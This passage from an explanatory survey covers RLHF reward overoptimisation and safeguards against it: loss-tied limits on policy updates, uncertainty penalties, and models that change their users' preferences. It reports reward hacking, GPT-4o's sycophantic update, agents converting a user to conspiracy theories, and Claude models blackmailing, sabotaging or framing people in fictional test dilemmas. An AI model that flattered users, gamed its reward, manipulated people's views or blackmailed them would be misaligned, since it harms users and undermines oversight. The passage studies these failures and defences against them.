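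In Prinster and colleagues' method, the loss is a constraint violation, which a program can check exactly. To apply the method to reward models, a developer could use the reward model's loss on a human comparison instead. The program could then estimate that loss under a new policy before the policy changes, far less conservatively than with Pinsker's inequality. However, the weights for long answers can be enormous, as they were for Ackermann and colleagues. The method also controls only the average risk and assumes that the situations the agent faces stay the same.

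### Stopping at a target score

A developer can also limit the score itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two automatic scores. One measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures in place of human judgement. When they trained on either score alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the score at which the average peaked the proxy point.

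They then trained the policy to stay as close as possible to its starting point while bringing both scores to their proxy points. The program gives a score more weight when it is too low and pushes it back down when it is too high. This method did better than ordinary training with fixed weights and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The two scores affected each other, so targets that accounted for this worked better than targets found for each score separately.

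The main difficulty is finding the proxy points, which took the researchers ten training runs. They also tried searching within a single run of twice the usual length, which saved computing time but sometimes settled on targets that were only locally optimal. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the approach to one language-model reward, and located the proxy point by training agents without a KL penalty and comparing their scores with a gold model's. Both approaches need something close to the true judgement. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that developers could occasionally freeze training and ask people.

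A target score also applies to only one reward model. After a refit, the same score may mean something different, so the developer has to find the target again. A tolerance for the loss can be reused more easily, because a loss of 0.60 always means the same quality of prediction.

### Pausing to refit

Krishna and Sahoo (2024) tested pausing the policy's training to update the reward model in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*. During the pause, their method, filtered reward fine-tuning (FRFT), has the policy answer prompts from an existing set of about 75,000 human comparisons. It then selects up to 2,000 comparisons whose answers resemble the policy's in style and refits the reward model to them before training resumes.

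The researchers tried four ways of selecting comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 1,000 pairs of answers for each result, comparing the FRFT policy with policies from ordinary training. The table shows how often the FRFT policy won after one round and after two:

| Selected comparisons | Against a reward model fitted to 2,000 random comparisons | Against a reward model fitted to 75,000 comparisons |
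|---|---|---|
| Both answers resemble the policy's | 54% → 55% | 38% → 41% |
| Half by the preferred answer, half by the rejected one | 50% → 53% | 36% → 55% |
| Rejected answer resembles the policy's | 53% → 57% | 37% → 55% |
| Preferred answer resembles the policy's | 56% → 59% | 40% → 41% |

Relevant comparisons mostly beat random ones, and two of the four versions outperformed a reward model trained on far more data. The selection also changed with the policy; only 51% to 71% of the prompts chosen in one round reappeared in the next.

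The results are inconsistent, though. The version that did best against the small random set lost to the large one, while the version that did worst against the small set beat the large one. Differences between single training runs may explain this. The policy was GPT-2 Medium, with 345 million parameters, and the experiment lasted only two rounds. Krishna and Sahoo also paused on a fixed schedule and collected no new human labels, so they tested refitting but not using loss to decide when to refit.

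Other researchers refit the reward model without waiting for a problem. Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during PPO training, continually adapting the reward model to the policy's latest answers. The policy learned faster than with a fixed reward model and generalised better to a separate set of prompts. Asghari and colleagues' online method updates the reward model on each batch before it updates the policy, but the size of the policy's next step does not depend on how well the reward model predicted the last batch.

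### Limits based on the reward model's uncertainty

Instead of measuring the loss, many methods have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty. The simplest ones subtract a penalty from the score of each answer:

adjusted score = score − λ · uncertainty.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) computes uncertainty during training by comparing the range of scores predicted for each answer with the ranges predicted for the latest answers. This discourages the policy from moving into areas where the reward model is uncertain. Because the method uses recent answers for comparison, it might miss a slow rise in uncertainty that affects all of them.

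*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the size of the penalty from a worst-case argument. The reward model believes that an answer's reward r follows some distribution. An imaginary adversary may replace this with a less favourable distribution, but has to pay β for each nat of KL divergence from the original. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

−β · ln(average of e^(−r/β)).

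For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this is μ − σ²/(2β). With β at 1, an answer with a predicted reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 counts as 1.5. If its standard deviation is 2, it counts as 0, so an answer with a certain reward of 1 is better.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that common training methods can give uncertain scores more influence. These methods compare several answers to the same prompt and rescale their scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If seven answers score 0 and a confusing one wrongly scores 5, the rescaled scores are −0.38 and 2.65, so the update mostly promotes the confusing answer. The proposed reward model uses conformal methods, like the one Zhao and colleagues used for robots, to give each answer a calibrated range of scores. This uncertainty is then used in training the policy.

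Some methods change the size of the policy's step. *ETR* (2026), which concerns rewards from automatic checks, starts from an approximate objective for a single sample,

ρ · A − (β/2) · (ρ − 1)²,

where ρ is the new probability divided by the old one, and A is the advantage. The best step is ρ − 1 = A/β. With β at 5, an advantage of 1 justifies raising a probability by 20%, while an advantage of 0.25 justifies only 5%. PPO's clipping uses the same range for both. This makes sense if a large advantage is a reliable sign of a good action. If a learned reward model overrates an answer, the advantage is large because of the error, and the rule takes a bigger step in the wrong direction.

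*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the direction of a policy change matters more than its size. A KL penalty discourages all departures from the reference policy equally, while SignCert-PO holds back only the updates where the reward model is unreliable. When a 1-billion-parameter policy was trained to summarise Reddit posts, SignCert-PO reached a higher peak gold score than any of the KL penalties tested. Its win rate was 60.0%, against 6.1% for a method that penalises disagreement among three reward models. Larger reward models in that ensemble did not help (5.9%).

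A win rate of 6% is so low that it may reflect poor tuning as well as a weakness in the idea. In a similar but not identical test by Ackermann and colleagues, a policy of this size had a win rate of 17.8% before any reinforcement learning. Still, the ensemble's failure fits a general worry about relying on models' own uncertainty estimates. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons can all make the same mistake, and their agreement can then be mistaken for confidence. Fresh human comparisons can reveal such a mistake, which is the main argument for measuring the loss despite the cost.

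### Rare mistakes and shared mistakes

A low average loss does not guarantee that raising the reward model's score will improve the policy, because a mistake that is rare today adds almost nothing to the average. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that the reward model badly overrates. About two comparisons in 10,000 include it, so with a maximum loss of 2 they add at most 0.0004 to the average. No practical measurement would detect such a small amount, but reinforcement learning could still make the trick common.

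Small steps give people a chance to notice the trick. With a step of 2 nats, its share could rise from one answer in 10,000 to 28% before anyone judged the new policy. With steps of 0.000625 nats, it could reach at most one in 1,600 after one round and one in 180 after four. By then, 10,000 comparisons would include about 110 with the trick, probably enough for a refit to correct the reward model. The cautious allowance is therefore useful even when the loss shows no sign of a problem. Small steps help less if a single mistake can cause serious harm, because the average loss gives a dangerous action the same weight as a clumsy sentence.

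The loss also does not reflect faults that all the policy's answers share, since these cancel out when two of its answers are compared. A developer can reduce this risk by including pairs in which one answer comes from an earlier policy. The loss then rises if the reward model predicts that people will prefer the new answer but they choose the old one.

### A higher loss without a worse reward model

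Anthropic and Meta both found that better or more similar answers were harder to rank, so the loss can also rise when nothing is wrong. When people prefer one answer to another only 55% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.688. A rule with a tolerance of 0.60 would then pause the policy permanently, because refitting could not bring the loss below 0.688.

The remedy is to measure only the part of the error that a better reward model could remove. This is easiest with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice (1 or 0). If people prefer an answer with probability p, even a perfect prediction has an average squared error of p(1 − p). Two people judging the same pair disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), exactly twice as much. The developer can therefore have two people judge each pair and compute

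avoidable error = average squared error − half the disagreement rate.

If the squared error is 0.25 and people disagree on 48% of pairs, the avoidable error is only 0.01, and the policy can continue. If they disagree on 30%, the avoidable error is 0.10, and the reward model needs work. Measuring disagreement requires a second judgement for every pair in the sample.

New prompts can also raise the loss, even if the policy hasn't changed. In that case, pausing the policy does not address the cause, but refitting the reward model on the new prompts would.

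### Accurate but slow teachers

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor guide for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the speed of learning depends on reward variance, which measures how much the scores of the policy's likely answers differ. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy changes slowly, even when the scores rank the answers correctly.

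They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. For a simplified policy that adjusts the probability of each answer separately, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, an imperfect reward model with a higher variance sometimes worked better than the true reward.

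This objection is strong against a rule based on accuracy but weaker against one based on log loss. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly but the scores differ by only 0.01, its accuracy is 100% and its loss is 0.688, close to guessing. For the average loss on the policy's own pairs to be as low as 0.60, the scores within a pair have to differ by about 0.2 or more on average, which implies a variance of at least 0.019. A low loss therefore rules out the most extreme cases. It does not guarantee that the policy will learn quickly on every prompt, because the average can be low even if the differences are large on some prompts and tiny on others.

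Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. This supports measuring the reward model on the current policy's answers, as the rule requires, rather than on a fixed benchmark.

### Predicting mistaken judgements

If people make predictable mistakes, the reward model's loss can fall as the policy's errors become more convincing, and the rule would then let the policy change faster.

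Something similar happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that flattered users too much. According to Lambert, the training included a reward model fitted to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal outweighed the main rewards. The update did well on OpenAI's usual benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers felt the model was off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that would have blocked the release. A reward model that predicted these users' ratings perfectly would have had a low loss throughout.

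A developer could set a separate tolerance for the reward model's loss on careful judgements. Experts with no time limit might judge 400 random pairs in each round, enough to detect a rise of 0.05 in that loss. If it rises while the loss on ordinary labels stays low, the policy is probably learning to please hurried judges. This addresses Christiano's more speculative concern about human overseers, but only for behaviour that the experts can judge correctly.

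## Keeping behaviour aligned when human judgements also change

A limit tied to the reward model's loss uses people's current judgements as the standard, but those judgements can also change during training, sometimes because of the agent.

### What a limit on the policy can and cannot fix

The agent's behaviour, the reward model's predictions and people's judgements can all change, but a limit on policy change directly constrains only the behaviour. The limit works best when the policy would otherwise leave the range in which the reward model is accurate. If people change their minds, the reward model becomes inaccurate even if the policy stays the same, and the developer has to collect new judgements and refit it. Changing the policy more slowly leaves more time for this.

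Neither a slower policy nor a refit helps if people's ratings differ from what they would value on reflection, with enough time and information to think the matter through. Suppose people compare a candid answer with a flattering one. On reflection, 20% of them would choose the flattering answer. When they rate quickly, 30% choose it at first, and the share rises to 90% as they get used to flattery. The developer refits the reward model so often that it always predicts the current share exactly:

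| Raters who choose the flattering answer | Loss on current ratings | Loss on reflective judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.86 |

With a tolerance of 0.60, the loss-tied rule would keep the policy fixed until the last row and then let it change a lot, just when the reward model is the worst guide to people's considered views. Measuring only the avoidable error would not help, because the reward model predicts the ratings as well as possible in every row, so that error is always zero.

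A change in ratings can also be an improvement. Someone who has learned some statistics may start to mark down answers they used to accept, so a developer can't treat every change in people's judgements as a fault to correct.

### How a learner can gain by changing its users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning programs that change the data they receive, an effect it calls auto-induced distributional shift. A news recommender that has to predict clicks can improve by learning what its readers like. It can also improve if its recommendations make readers more predictable or drive away the unpredictable ones. The shift isn't always harmful, because a good collision warning also changes the data it receives when drivers crash less.

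A program may not learn to cause such a shift even when the shift would improve its results. If a recommender learns only from the current click, training does not reward it for making readers more predictable later. Krueger and colleagues tested whether a different training method could lead a program to cause such shifts while its goal stayed the same.

In one test, an agent chose at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but added a full point at the next step. Always cooperating averages 0 points per step, and always defecting averages −0.5. Training counted only the immediate reward, so the agent should have learned to defect, and with the basic method it did.

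The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had been cooperating scored higher, so the program copied them, and with large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, could also fail without population-based training. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time because it usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate when it was collecting the reward for having cooperated before.

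Cooperation was harmless in this game, but it stands for any sacrifice now that makes later inputs more favourable. The researchers next simulated a news service with several types of reader and article. At each step, the program drew a reader, the recommender chose an article for the top position, and the reader clicked on something. Seeing an article always increased that type of reader's interest in its topic. Readers also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them.

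Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 recommenders and a selection step every ten time steps. With selection, accuracy improved faster, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. Selection increased the shift among recommenders with an accuracy above 60% but reduced it among weaker ones. More capable learners may therefore be more likely to benefit from changing their users.

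The researchers built the readers' responses into the simulation, so it does not show how strongly real news changes people. It does show that the choice of training method can increase a program's influence even if its goal stays the same. Developers who try several versions of a chatbot on users and keep the most popular one are selecting in a similar way.

As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its investment. This "context swapping" mostly worked in the cooperation game but did not work well in the news simulation.

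### Choosing which judgements count

Even a developer who knew exactly how an agent would change people would have to decide which of their judgements to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this choice with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- S, the possible situations
- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
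- A, the agent's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to a new situation s′ and a new state of mind θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in state of mind θ would give.

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a single reward function. When a person's judgements change, the same action can get different rewards depending on how they have changed. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, mathematics alone doesn't determine which policy is right.

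In the paper's main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially objects and would score this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. If the agent adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An agent that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

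Another example concerns Derek, whose ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. A third concerns clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which makes them trust later recommendations less. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives using examples like these:

| Objective | Whose judgement scores the agent | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The agent gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob |
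| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections do not count, so converting Bob pays off even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early views, or push Derek into a life he comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the agent | It gives up on helping people improve their views beyond that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
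| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the agent may not alter how their views develop | Often the agent can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | It favours clickbait and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the agent may still lead people away from it |
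| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often only inaction is acceptable to all of them |

ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, accepts a policy only if its expected reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing under every reachable reward function. Among the policies that pass, it picks one whose expected reward cannot be raised under one function without lowering it under another. This allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome, such as good teaching. But Bob's possible selves disagree about conspiracy theories, so in his case the agent has to do nothing.

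According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual way of training language models on human preferences is closest to using the final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore earn a higher rating by persuading the reader as well as by being good.

The objection to the initial reward also applies to repeated feedback rounds. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer first fits the reward model, the agent learns to keep him one. Refitting may not help, because Bob will keep asking for conspiracy theories, so the reward model's loss on his answers would be low in every round.

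Changing how far ahead the agent plans has mixed effects. An agent that plans only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but one that plans a single step ahead will choose clickbait. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. The researchers also proved that an agent that maximises real-time reward will permanently change a person's mind once it plans far enough ahead, if the change raises the person's average long-run reward above anything possible without it.

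These simple examples show that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a perfect objective exists, but they point out that people manage without one when they help friends whose preferences change.

### Whether slower change prevents influence

Carroll and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent plans, not how fast its policy changes. Their model still shows that slower training has a limit, because an agent can influence people even if its policy never changes. Once a policy shows Bob conspiracy theories, his views change during ordinary use, and a step limit of zero would only keep that policy in place.

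When a policy and people's tastes change together and nothing pulls those tastes back, slowing the policy's changes may only delay the drift. Suppose flattery is measured on a scale where 0 is the amount people would want on reflection, and people always prefer 2 points more than they are used to. If they fully get used to each new level before the next round, a policy that moves 2 points a round reaches 20 after ten rounds, and one that moves half a point a round reaches 20 after forty.

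Now suppose that friends, experience or other sources of information undo a fifth of the effect each round. People used to a level of b then prefer 0.8b + 2, which equals b when b is 10. In this invented example, the outside influences stop the drift at 10, and the size of the policy's steps affects only how soon it gets there.

Gradual change may also be harder to notice. The workers in MacGlashan and colleagues' dog-training experiment judged each action against the behaviour they had already seen. If people judge a chatbot the same way, they might object to a sudden jump but accept the same change made in twenty small steps.

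Slower change is more useful if developers use the extra time to compare the agent with something it hasn't influenced. They could ask people who do not use the agent to judge its answers alongside those of an early version. If users and non-users increasingly disagree, the agent may be changing its users' standards, though users may also have learned something that non-users haven't.

Limiting the agent's total distance from the reference policy could help more, because it restricts how flattering the agent can become, however people's preferences change. But if the agent acts over many steps, small changes in its choices can still add up to a large effect on a person, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulation.

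### OpenAI's sycophancy incident

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how users' ratings can conflict with more careful judgement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

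Before the release, some expert testers were concerned about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The update had done well in A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI had to choose between these results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

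A limit tied to the loss on thumbs ratings would probably not have prevented this, since a reward model can predict such ratings well. Also checking the main reward signal might not have helped, because signals can stay accurate while the balance between them changes.

Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. The change in weights makes training favour flattery, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

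A limit tied to the loss could have caught this if OpenAI had tested the combined reward on careful expert comparisons. If the experts always preferred the candid answer, changing the weights in the example would raise the loss from 0.51 to 0.80, above a tolerance of 0.60. The comparisons would again need to include answers from the earlier model.

OpenAI decided to let problems with a model's behaviour block future releases, even if A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

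The incident lasted only a few days, so it is not evidence that the model changed what users wanted. But in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

Developers would depend less on constant feedback if an agent's training also made it behave well in situations nobody had judged. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* by giving Anthropic's Claude models fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goals. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses, and the researchers think this largely explains why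 the model sometimes misbehaved.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples by the reward model's scores worked even worse, probably because the reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of this data it fell to about 1%.

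Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests. The conversations were quite unlike the tests, in which the model itself had to act. The resulting model also did best in a broader automated audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

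In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements from such documents survived later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for agents that keep changing. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward.

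In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks, which isn't possible for problems people have yet to recognise.

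Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude Mythos 5.2 can also solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more signs of poor alignment. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor the model's internal activity directly.

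These results suggest that training can improve behaviour well beyond its examples, but not reliably enough to replace fresh judgements. A written constitution also doesn't settle whose values should count. It stays the same when users' ratings drift, but the company that writes it decides what good behaviour is, which makes it a version of Carroll and colleagues' privileged reward.

### Slowing whole generations of models

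Some proposals would slow the development of new models instead of limiting how fast one policy changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. A wait would give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, but its length is fixed, whereas a loss-tied limit would last until the measurements improved. Using a forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited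 because companies would continue their research with the previous model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.
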